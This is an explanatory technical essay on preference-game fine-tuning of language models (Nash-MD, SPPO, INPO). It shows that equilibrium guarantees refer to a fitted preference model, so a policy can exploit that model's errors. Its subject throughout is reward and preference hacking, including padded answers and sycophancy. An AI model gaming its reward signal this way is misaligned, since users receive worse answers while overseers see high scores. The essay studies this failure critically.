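# Why Nash equilibria of preference games do not prevent exploitation of the preference model

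## The preference game: two policies and a fixed preference model

Nash learning from human feedback and its close relatives fine-tune large language models on human preferences through a game between two players. Each player chooses a language model, both models answer the same prompt, and a third model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first answer to the second. Training searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. At the equilibrium, no competing language model wins more than half of its comparisons against the trained one. But those comparisons use the third model's estimates, and developers fitted that model before the game began. Where its estimates are wrong, the trained model can be unbeatable in the game and still give answers that people dislike.

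Preference-game methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) credits with the success of ChatGPT's release. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating each one with the reward model. Preference games keep the first step and change the other two.

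In this literature, a language model is called a *policy* and written π. For each prompt x, it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Fine-tuning moves probability from some responses to others.

### From pairwise labels to a preference model

The preference model starts from a set of comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers use comparisons largely because people find them easier than scoring a single answer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers gather this data from groups of people through graphical interfaces, sometimes calibrating across individual labellers and not always documenting how. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels can also come from expert raters, other AI models or programs that verify a task.

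The *true preferences*, P\*, give the probability P\*(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for a prompt x. Each label is one random sample from P\*. Nobody observes P\* directly, and most pairs of responses have no labels, so developers fit a model to the labels they have and use it to predict preferences for the other pairs. The standard choice is a reward model, but preference games mostly use a more general kind of model.

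A *reward model* reads a prompt and one response and returns one score, r(y). To connect scores with comparisons, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P̂(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The hat marks an estimate. Suppose three responses A, B and C have scores 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability 0.75, B beats C with probability 0.75, and A beats C with probability 0.90. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change these probabilities. Fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on score differences, which finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The gap between A and B and the gap between B and C together determine the gap between A and C, so the first two probabilities fix the third, whatever the labels for that pair are.

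A *preference model* takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns the probability P̂(y ≻ y′ | x) that y is preferred, without scoring each response separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −log P̂(winner ≻ loser) for each label. The paper assumes one property, antisymmetry, which means that P̂(y ≻ y′) and P̂(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. The probability is therefore 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. Every Bradley-Terry model yields a preference model of this kind, but a preference model can also represent cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single set of scores can produce.

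With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the fitted P̂ would equal P\* on every pair in the data. Munos and colleagues prove this and note that in practice, with finite data, the quality of the approximation depends on how many labels lie nearby. Papers in this area often use one symbol for both the fitted model and the human probabilities it estimates. Here P̂ always means the fitted model and P\* the human probabilities.

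### Payoffs and equilibrium

The *preference game* has two players. The first picks a policy π and the second picks a policy π′. A prompt arrives, each policy produces a response, and the first player receives the probability under P̂ that its response wins, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies produce:

P̂(π ≻ π′) = average of P̂(y ≻ y′ | x), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

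The second player receives 1 − P̂(π ≻ π′). The payoffs sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Antisymmetry also makes the game symmetric, so if the players swap policies, they swap payoffs. If both play the same policy, each receives 1/2.

With one prompt and three possible responses, the game can be written as a small table. Each entry below is the first player's payoff, a probability from the Bradley-Terry example.

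| First player's response | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Policies may randomize. If the first player answers A half the time and B half the time while the second always answers B, the first player earns 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.625 and the second earns 0.375.

The equilibrium policy π\* solves

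π\* = arg max over π of (min over π′ of P̂(π ≻ π′))

The inner minimum is a policy's value against the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum is reached by the policy whose worst case is highest. Always answering C has a worst case of 0.10, against an opponent who always answers A. Always answering B has a worst case of 0.25, and the even mixture of A and B has 0.375. Always answering A guarantees 0.50. No policy can guarantee more, since an opponent can copy it and hold it to 0.50. When both players always answer A, neither gains by switching, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

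In this table A is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other response with probability above 1/2, so the equilibrium policy always gives A. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy has to mix responses. Munos and colleagues construct a population of three equally large groups, each indifferent in every comparison except one. Averaged over the groups, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. Any fixed response therefore loses to some other response two times in three. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem guarantees that every table of this kind has an equilibrium policy, with or without cycles.

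The table for a real language model is too large to write out because the possible responses include every text up to some length, so training uses samples. In the common form of self-play, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, P̂ compares them with one another, and each response gets a reward equal to the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Training then raises the probability of the responses that won more often, and the process repeats with new samples.

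Most versions of the game also charge the players for straying from a starting point. The *reference policy* μ is typically the model as it stood before preference training, and the charge is a *KL penalty* of strength τ. Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π, μ), is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that μ rarely gives. The first player's payoff becomes

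P̂(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

so that each player pays for its own departure and collects for the opponent's, which keeps the game constant-sum. Take the table above with a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, and set τ to 0.1. Always answering A now costs about 0.11, and the equilibrium softens to roughly 91 percent A, 7.5 percent B and 1.5 percent C. A larger τ pulls it further toward μ. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of μ, and developers may want to stay close to a policy that they know to be safe. The penalty is a rough instrument for the first purpose. It measures distance from μ and, as Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, observe, takes no account of how uncertain the preference model is about any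 particular response.

### Where the methods come from

The equilibrium idea predates its use on language models. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied systems such as search engines, which can show a user two rankings and learn only which one the user favours. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner. They dropped the assumption, treated the matrix of win probabilities as a game, and named its solution the *von Neumann winner*, a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. They also showed that when a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, had reached the same solution in the 1960s and called it the minimax winner.

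In a 2023 preprint, Munos and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning language models and called it Nash learning from human feedback. During training, their policy plays against a mixture of its current version and the reference policy. They tested the method on text summarization.

Two methods are called self-play preference optimization. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, SPO, and proved that because the game is symmetric, a single policy can reach the minimax winner by playing against itself. Its experiments were on simulated control tasks. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently introduced the second, SPPO, which was designed for language models. In each round of SPPO, the policy plays against its version from the previous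 round.

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) turned the same search for an equilibrium into a sequence of regression problems on large batches of samples. They used GPT-4 to judge which response won and included its own answers in the comparisons, alongside those of the model in training.

### Reward hacking and the fixed referee

*Reward hacking* happens when a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for a goal and the goal suffers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it for language models as optimization that shifts probability toward outputs that maximize the stand-in score while the true objective gets worse. Padded answers and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) are familiar cases. The problem is older than language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng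 and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that learned to leave a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores correlate with quality. Under stronger optimization, the policy produces kinds of responses that were rare in the preference model's training data. The scores for these responses depend on surface features that happened to accompany quality in the labelled examples.

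A preference model can fail in the same way. Gupta and colleagues call this "preference hacking" and trace it to the large errors that fitted models make outside the labelled data, where some responses receive spuriously high win probabilities. The term used here is *preference-model exploitation*, which means that a policy wins under P̂ through responses that P̂ overrates and that people would not prefer. In symbols, P̂(π ≻ μ) is well above 1/2 while P\*(π ≻ μ) is below it. Suppose that in the table above A is a long, confident and mistaken answer, and that people would choose it over B only 30 percent of the time. The table still shows 0.75 because it holds the values of P̂, so the equilibrium policy still answers A.

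The two players are the policies π and π′. The preference model determines the result of each comparison but is not a player. In the standard setup, developers collect labels, fit P̂ and freeze it before the game starts. Each player can then choose a row or column of the table, but neither can change an entry. Self-play generates new comparisons in every round. SPPO scores all of them with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that existed before training began, so further rounds add no information about what people prefer.

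Some variants collect new labels while the policy trains, and some let an adversary vary the preference model, but these are exceptions. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing analyses take the preference game as fixed and known and study how quickly an algorithm reaches its equilibrium.

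## What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

The theorems behind preference games guarantee that there is an equilibrium policy π\* that no other policy beats, and that after a given number of training steps, the trained policy lies within a stated distance of π\*. Both guarantees hold for every antisymmetric preference model, including models that are wrong about what people prefer.

### What "unbeatable" covers

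In the game without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies

P̂(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π′

"Every policy" covers all probability distributions over responses, including policies that no training run would find and policies built with full knowledge of π\*. But the condition allows ties, so π\* may only break even against a given rival. It also concerns averages, so a single answer from π\* can lose to a single answer from π′, as happens under cyclic preferences.

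The theorem says that for every antisymmetric P̂ there exists a π\* such that, for every π′, the equilibrium condition holds. Because π\* is chosen after P̂, a different P̂ generally gives a different π\*, and the theorem holds for both. Protection against errors in P̂ would require the opposite order of quantifiers, with one policy that does well under every preference model that is plausible given the labels.

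A KL penalty changes the condition to

P̂(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π\*, μ) − τ KL(π′, μ)

An opponent that is further from μ than π\* is can therefore win more than half of its comparisons. In the earlier example with τ = 0.1, an opponent that always answers A wins 52.5 percent of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, but its penalty is about 0.035 larger, so its overall payoff is slightly lower. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly state in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that the equilibrium policy of their game wins at least half the time if the KL terms are negligible.

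### Exploitability and the duality gap

Game theorists measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by how much the best opponent could gain against it. This gain is the policy's *exploitability*:

exploitability(π) = (max over π′ of P̂(π′ ≻ π)) − 1/2

Theorems about preference games often use the *duality gap* instead, which is the highest score any policy gets against π minus the lowest score π gets against any policy. In a symmetric game, the same opponent produces both scores, so the duality gap is twice the exploitability. The values below are for the table of A, B and C without a penalty.

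| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | always A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Always B | always A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C equally often | always A | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| A and B equally often | always A | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Always A | always A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of zero means only that π satisfies the equilibrium condition. A gap of ε means that π wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons against every policy. Both guarantees are about wins under P̂, so a policy that always answers A has a gap of zero even if A is the confident mistake from the earlier example.

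*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to many players and describes duality gaps as measures of "alignment quality". In its theory, all players share one source of preferences, and the gap measures distance from the equilibrium of that source. The gap would measure alignment only if the source were accurate. For a version of the method that draws on several sources, the paper reports experiments but no formal guarantee.

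### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues analyse the algorithm Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a method that improves a probability distribution step by step and penalizes each step according to its size. Each step of Nash-MD has two parts.

The algorithm first builds an opponent, mₜ, by blending the current policy πₜ with the reference policy μ:

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ηₜτ) · μ(y)^(ηₜτ)

Here ηₜ is the step size, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. The blend is a *geometric mixture*, which averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, so a response that either policy makes extremely unlikely tends to stay unlikely in the blend.

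Nash-MD then finds the policy that does best against mₜ, minus a charge for moving away from mₜ:

πₜ₊₁ = arg max over π of [ηₜ P̂(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π, mₜ)]

The solution is πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(ηₜ P̂(y ≻ mₜ)). Each response starts from its probability in the blend and gains weight according to how often it beats the blend.

Two steps on the table of A, B and C show the pattern, again with τ at 0.1 and a uniform μ. The theorem uses ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), so the first step size is 10 and the first blend is μ. Against μ, A wins 72 percent of the time, B wins 50 percent and C wins 28 percent. The update gives a policy of about 89 percent A, 10 percent B and 1 percent C. In the second step, the blend pulls this policy back toward μ, to 58, 28 and 14 percent, and the update then moves it to 90, 9 and 1 percent. The equilibrium is roughly 91, 7.5 and 1.5 percent.

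Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, π\*, and that after T steps

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound holds for every T and for any number of possible responses. It applies to the last policy that the algorithm produces, so developers do not need to store earlier ones. Only τ and T appear on the right-hand side. The accuracy of P̂ does not appear, and the proof shows why. At each step the distance to π\* obeys

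KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηₜτ) KL(π\*, πₜ) + 2ηₜ²

so it shrinks by a fixed proportion and then grows by a small amount. The proof of this inequality uses three facts about P̂:

- Its values lie between 0 and 1, which limits the added term.
- The blend mₜ wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself.
- In the penalized game, π\* scores at least 1/2 against mₜ, because π\* is the equilibrium.

Every antisymmetric preference model has these properties, however badly it predicts what people want.

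The bound also depends heavily on τ. With τ at 0.1, it falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues set τ to 0.008 and trained for 10,000 steps, for which the formula gives 12.5. That figure is only a rough guide to scale, because a step in the experiment differs from a step in the theorem. In the theorem, a policy is a table with one entry per response, and each step is solved exactly. In the experiment, a neural network is updated one gradient step at a time, the two policies are blended token by token, and the blending weight stays constant instead of shrinking. Munos and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that the experimental version keeps the essence of the method.

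Nobody can compute a language model's exploitability exactly, because that would require finding its best opponent, so experiments can only give a lower limit. Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies in the penalized game, using the preference model from training. A Nash-MD policy beat the policy from plain self-play 54.7 percent of the time, so the self-play policy has an exploitability of at least about 0.05. None of the other 13 policies won more than 47.1 percent of the time against that Nash-MD policy, but a policy trained specifically to beat it might have done better.

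### SPPO

The game behind SPPO has no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues build the method on multiplicative weights, a rule for repeated games that Freund and Schapire analysed in 1999:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η P̂(y ≻ πₜ | x))

The opponent is the current policy, and the starting model plays no role after the first round. Suppose two responses are equally likely, and one wins 70 percent of its comparisons against the current policy while the other wins 30 percent. With η = 1, the first becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the second after one round. If both win rates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.2 after two rounds.

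The *average policy* picks one of the T policies from training at random and answers with it. Wu and colleagues prove that if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the duality gap of this policy is O(1/√T), meaning at most some constant divided by √T. They assume that the model can carry out each update exactly.

The average policy matters because the individual policies may not converge. In a game with cyclic preferences, the response that beats the most probable one gains probability until it becomes the most probable, and then the response that beats it starts to gain. The policies can circle the equilibrium indefinitely while their average approaches it.

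Wu and colleagues note that the constant in their convergence bound is large. With the best step size, their proof gives a gap of at most 2√(L/T) after T rounds, where L is the negative log of the probability that the starting model assigns to its least likely response. For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, L is at least about 2,000, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about 800,000 rounds. The experiments ran for three rounds, for which the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, and so guarantees nothing. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem does not establish this.

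The implementation departs from the theorem in other ways. It replaces the rescaling factor in the update with a constant, and Wu and colleagues evaluate the policy from each round rather than the average policy that the theorem covers.

### INPO

Zhang and colleagues' iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) keeps the KL penalty but uses the current policy as the opponent. Its practical advantage is that developers can fit each update from labels of which response won, without estimating any response's win rate. Zhang and colleagues prove one bound for the average policy and another for the last policy. Both bounds also assume that the log-ratio between any policy that arises in training and μ never exceeds some number B. In the table, C is the larger of 1 and Bτ.

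| Method | Opponent at each step | Policy covered | Bound after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | blend of current policy and μ | last | KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) |
| SPPO | current policy | average | duality gap of O(1/√T) |
| INPO | current policy | average | duality gap of O(1/√T) |
| INPO | current policy | last | KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)) |

### Whose preferences the bounds refer to

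Every quantity in these bounds comes from P̂. The policy π\* solves the game that P̂ defines, the KL bounds measure distance to π\*, and the duality gap is computed from win rates under P̂. A guarantee about people's preferences would need a term for the difference between P̂ and P\*, such as the largest error on any pair of responses, and none of the theorems contains one. Raising T brings the trained policy closer to π\* but does not change P̂.

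The word "oracle" often obscures this in the papers. Wu and colleagues use it for a human annotator or a language model that states which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues assume that an oracle exists and that the algorithm can query it. In the theorems, the oracle's answers define what winning means, so the oracle cannot be wrong. If people answered every query, P̂ would equal P\* and the theorems would be about human preferences. Munos and colleagues describe a variant in which a person compares each pair as soon as the policies produce it, and they point out that errors in a fitted model would not affect it.

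In the language-model experiments, fitted models replaced the oracle. SPPO used PairRM. Zhang and colleagues, citing the cost of human annotation, generated labels with a reward model in some runs and a pairwise preference model in others. Munos and colleagues trained their preference model on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries, and at its best it agreed with about 78 percent of the labels in a test set of high-confidence comparisons. The convergence theorem does not account for the remaining 22 percent. How much error a guarantee could tolerate depends on conditions that the theorem does not state.

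### The value of the game is always 1/2

The *value* of a two-player game is the payoff the first player can guarantee with its best policy. In a preference game, antisymmetry alone fixes the value at 1/2.

When a policy π plays against itself, both players draw from the same distribution, so comparing y with y′ is as likely as comparing y′ with y. By antisymmetry, the first player's payoffs in those two comparisons add up to 1. The first player's average payoff, P̂(π ≻ π), is therefore 1/2 for every π.

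The first player cannot guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can copy its policy. Likewise, the opponent cannot hold the first player below 1/2, because the first player can copy the opponent. In symbols,

max over π of (min over π′ of P̂(π ≻ π′)) ≤ 1/2 ≤ min over π′ of (max over π of P̂(π ≻ π′))

Von Neumann's theorem makes the two outer quantities equal, so both are 1/2. The KL penalty does not alter the result, since two identical policies pay identical charges, and a more general minimax theorem covers the penalized game. ∎

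The argument does not refer to people, so reaching the value of the game is not evidence that the answers are good. A win rate of 1/2 in self-play is not evidence of progress either, because an untrained policy also wins half of its comparisons against itself. The win rate against a fixed earlier policy, such as μ, changes during training, but if it is also computed with P̂, it measures progress only according to P̂.

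### Two useless preference models

We can test the theorems on preference models that are plainly useless. Suppose the table of A, B and C gives the true preferences P\*, so people actually prefer A to B and B to C.

The first test model returns 1/2 for every pair, as if it had learned nothing from its labels. It is antisymmetric, so the theorems apply. Without a penalty, every policy wins half of its comparisons against every other, so every policy is an equilibrium with a duality gap of zero, including one that always gives the worst answer. SPPO multiplies all probabilities by the same factor, so it never changes its starting model. With the penalty, the payoff reduces to 1/2 − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ), and the only equilibrium is μ. Nash-MD reaches μ in its first step and stays there.

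The second test model is also antisymmetric, but it reverses every preference, so that P̂(y ≻ y′) = P\*(y′ ≻ y). Its equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy under P̂, so it wins at most half against every policy under P\*. The theorem's guarantee holds under P̂ even though people would not favour this policy over any alternative. In the table, the policy always answers C, which people prefer to A only 10 percent of the time.

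| Preference model | Value | Equilibrium without penalty | True win rate against μ | Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | True win rate against μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (P̂ = P\*) | 1/2 | always A | 0.72 | 91% A, 7.5% B, 1.5% C | 0.69 |
| Always 1/2 | 1/2 | every policy | 0.28 to 0.72 | μ | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 1/2 | always C | 0.28 | 1.5% A, 7.5% B, 91% C | 0.31 |

Nash-MD approaches the penalized equilibrium in all three rows under the same bound, 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The true win rates differ only because P̂ differs.

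When preferences are cyclic, a preference model that is wrong about every pair can lead to the same equilibrium policy as a perfect one. In the three-group population described earlier, the equilibrium policy mixes the three responses evenly. Reversing every preference reverses the cycle, but the even mixture is still the equilibrium.

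## Why the opposing policy does not expose the preference model's errors

In a preference game, the opponent tries to find responses that beat the current policy. It is natural to expect that if the policy relied on an exploit, the opponent would find a response that defeats it, and the exploit would stop working. Some of the literature encourages this expectation. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy a preference game produces as "resistant to adversarial preference comparisons". *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) motivates seeking an equilibrium on the grounds that its policies "may be more robust" and less tied to the policy that generated the data.

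Whether an opponent can catch an exploit depends on what it earns for doing so.

### What the opponent can punish

Suppose a policy always gives the exploit response h, which P̂ ranks high and people rank low. The opposing policy's payoff for a response g is P̂(g ≻ h), so g is worth playing only if P̂ ranks g above h. Human preferences between the two responses do not affect this payoff.

| | P̂ favours g over h | P̂ favours h over g |
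|---|---|---|
| People prefer g to h | The opponent gains by giving a better answer | The opponent loses by giving a better answer |
| People prefer h to g | The opponent gains by giving a worse answer | The opponent loses by giving a worse answer |

The hope that an adversary will punish cheating depends on the top-left cell. In the top-right cell, P̂ penalizes the opponent for using its honest reply. In the bottom-left cell, g is a stronger exploit than h, so an opponent that plays g pushes the policy from a bad response to a worse one.

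Self-play works well in games such as chess and Go, where an unsound trick eventually meets an opponent that refutes it. The rules of chess define what counts as a win, so they always identify the winner correctly. In a preference game, P̂ determines the winner, and it can be wrong. Even a perfect opponent, able to exploit every quirk of P̂, would get no information from the game about where P̂ differs from P\*.

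An opponent could expose the preference model's errors only if it had some influence over that model. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) design a game with such an adversary, which chooses both a policy and a preference model from a plausible set, whereas the ordinary opponent chooses only a policy.

Three small games show what the ordinary opponent achieves. None of them has a KL penalty, which in practice restrains all the movements described below.

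### An exploit that beats every other response

Suppose P̂ wrongly gives h a win probability above 1/2 against every other response, making h a Condorcet winner under P̂. Always answering h is then an equilibrium, as always answering A was in the first table. It is the only equilibrium because an opponent that always answers h has an average win probability above 1/2 against any policy that sometimes answers something else. The opponent ties when the policy answers h and wins more than half the time otherwise.

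The opponent's search succeeds in this game and makes matters worse, because the best reply to every honest policy is h.

The size of the margins does not matter. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a response y₄ beats three other responses in 53, 52 and 51 percent of comparisons, and the equilibrium policy always outputs y₄.

The same numbers can illustrate exploitation. Suppose they come from P̂, and people would in fact choose y₄ only 47, 48 and 49 percent of the time. P̂ is then wrong by 6, 4 and 2 percentage points on three pairs and right on the other three. An accurate model would lead to a policy that never gives y₄ and mixes the other three responses in the proportions 1, 4 and 1, but the fitted model leads to a policy that gives only y₄. The harm here is mild, since people would choose even the best alternative over y₄ only 53 percent of the time. If people chose y₄ 10 percent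 of the time, P̂ would be wrong by more than 40 points on those pairs, but the equilibrium policy would still give only y₄.

Ahmed and colleagues call the mild version the "fragile consensus" problem. A policy can concentrate on responses whose advantage is too small to distinguish from noise, and a small change in the estimates can then reverse the ranking. Separating a true win rate of 51 percent from 50 percent by two standard errors takes about 10,000 labels on that pair. Preference datasets rarely have more than a few labels for any pair, so P̂ has to estimate such margins from other comparisons.

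High average accuracy does not prevent exploitation either. A thousand possible responses to a prompt make 499,500 pairs, and h appears in 999 of them. If people rank h last, it becomes a Condorcet winner under P̂ only if P̂ is on the wrong side of 1/2 for all 999 of those pairs. P̂ can be exactly right about the other 498,501, which makes its error rate 0.2 percent, and the equilibrium policy will still give the worst response every time. With n responses the error rate is 2/n, so it shrinks as n grows. If people rank h higher, fewer errors are enough, because h really does beat the responses below it. If they rank it second, one error is enough, though the policy then loses much less by giving it.

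The problem would barely show up in a test set. Among 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the 499,500, about ten would include h. Real test sets may include h even less often, because their responses come from an existing policy that may give h far less than once in a thousand times. Suppose both responses in every comparison come from a policy that gives h once in a million times. A set of 92,820 comparisons, the number Munos and colleagues used to train their preference model, would have about a one-in-six chance of including h.

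### When the preference model is built on scores

Now let P̂ be a Bradley-Terry model. The response with the highest score beats every other response with probability above 1/2, so it is a Condorcet winner, and the only equilibrium is to give it every time. Ordinary reward maximization also gives this response every time, because doing so maximizes the average score. Liu and colleagues prove that the two solutions coincide when there are no ties. If the reward model scores h highest, both methods produce h.

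The opponent matters even less if win probabilities are linear in score differences:

P̂(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + k(r(y) − r(y′))

with k small enough to keep every value between 0 and 1. Averaging over the responses of both policies gives

P̂(π ≻ π′) = 1/2 + k(average score of π) − k(average score of π′)

The opponent's policy appears only in the last term, which π cannot affect, so the best response to any opponent is the policy with the highest average score. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) studies games of this kind, in which the payoff is the difference between two ratings, and concludes that the choice of opponent "makes no difference to the solution".

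Bradley-Terry probabilities are nearly linear in the score difference when scores are close. A difference of 0.4 gives a win probability of 0.599, and a linear approximation with slope k = 1/4 gives 0.6. The log-odds are exactly linear, since log(P̂/(1 − P̂)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Gupta and colleagues use this fact, which they credit to earlier work, to describe reward maximization as a preference game against a fixed opponent, with log-odds as the payoff. Under that description, RLHF always had an opponent, and any other opponent would have led to the same policy.

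The equivalence holds when the developer can choose among all policies, but Munos and colleagues show that it can fail when the choice is restricted. In their example, three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the only policies allowed are those that give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Among these, the mixture of the first two responses has the highest average score, 0.73. Always giving the third response has an average score of 0.69 but wins 50 of every 99 comparisons against the mixture. A strong KL penalty can act like a soft version of such a restriction, so the two objectives can lead to different policies in practice. Both objectives are still computed from the same scores, so any error in the scores affects both.

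A preference model that is not Bradley-Terry can also disagree with a reward model fitted to the same labels. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers who rank three responses. From best to worst, two labellers rank them y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Response y₃ beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium of the preference game is to always choose y₃. Response y₁ has the best average rank and gets the highest fitted score, so maximizing reward leads to y₁ instead.

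Suppose P̂ returns these vote shares but is wrong about y₃, and people would actually choose either of the others over it. The game then selects y₃, the exploit, while reward maximization avoids it. If P̂ overrates y₁ instead, reward maximization selects y₁ and the game avoids it. Replacing scores with pairwise comparisons changes which errors are exploited, but the example doesn't suggest that either method is better in general.

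### How a stronger opponent raises the pressure toward an exploit

Under a Bradley-Terry model, every opponent leads to the same equilibrium, but the choice of opponent affects how strongly training pushes toward it. Suppose h has a score of 6 and an honest response has a score of 4, although people prefer the honest one. The table compares the two responses against opponents of increasing strength.

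| Opponent's score | Win rate of h | Win rate of the honest response | Gain from switching to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.38 |

Against an opponent with a score of 0, both responses win almost every time, so the policy gains little by switching to h. Against an opponent with a score of 4, the honest response only ties, so switching gives a large improvement. The error in the scores is the same in every row, but the reward for exploiting it is about 25 times larger against the stronger opponent.

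Balduzzi and colleagues describe this effect as a reason to use self-play. When a player is much stronger than its opponent, its win probability is close to the ceiling and the learning signal vanishes. Self-play maintains the signal by supplying opponents of increasing strength. In chess, a stronger signal leads to better play because ratings summarize games that players have actually won. In a preference game the ratings are the fitted scores, so a stronger signal leads toward whatever has a high fitted score, including h.

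Under the update rule behind SPPO with a step size of 1, each round multiplies the odds of h relative to the honest response by about 1.016 if the opponent has a score of 0, and by about 1.46 if it has a score of 4. Raising those odds a hundredfold takes about 300 rounds against the weaker opponent and about 12 against the stronger one. In self-play between these two responses, the gain from h stays at 0.38 as the policy adopts h, because h's win rate against the honest response is as far above one half as the honest response's win rate against h is below it.

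Developers can change the opponent in this way without intending to build a game. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, and with a KL penalty its solution is the best response to the policy that produced those pairs. Calandriello and colleagues studied an online version, in which the current policy produces the pairs and a trained preference model labels them. They proved that the online version's solution is the Nash equilibrium of the penalised preference game and that its expected update matches the self-play update. Switching from the fixed dataset to fresh samples replaces a fixed opponent with the policy itself, even if the source of the preferences stays the same.

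Stronger opponents also increase the pressure toward good responses, as long as P̂ rates those responses highly. Munos and colleagues compared a policy trained by self-play with one trained only to beat the starting model. PaLM 2 Large, a separate language model used as a judge, preferred the self-play policy in 78.9 percent of comparisons. P̂ probably still tracked quality on the responses that training had reached, although a judge model may share some of P̂'s preferences. Policies trained against a blend of the current and starting models, with a modest weight on the starting model, did best overall, which suggests that the strongest available opponent is not always the most useful.

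### A cycle that contains an exploit

The best case for the opponent is that P̂ correctly predicts that at least one response beats h. Suppose there are three honest responses, a, b and c. Under P̂, a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a, and people agree. With only these responses, the equilibrium policy gives each of them a third of the time. Now add h, which under P̂ always beats a and b and always loses to c.

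| | against a | against b | against c | against h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new equilibrium policy gives b, c and h each a third of the time. Against this mixture, b, c and h each win half of their comparisons and a wins a third, so no opponent can win more than half. The exploit h has replaced a because it does at least as well as a against every response in the table.

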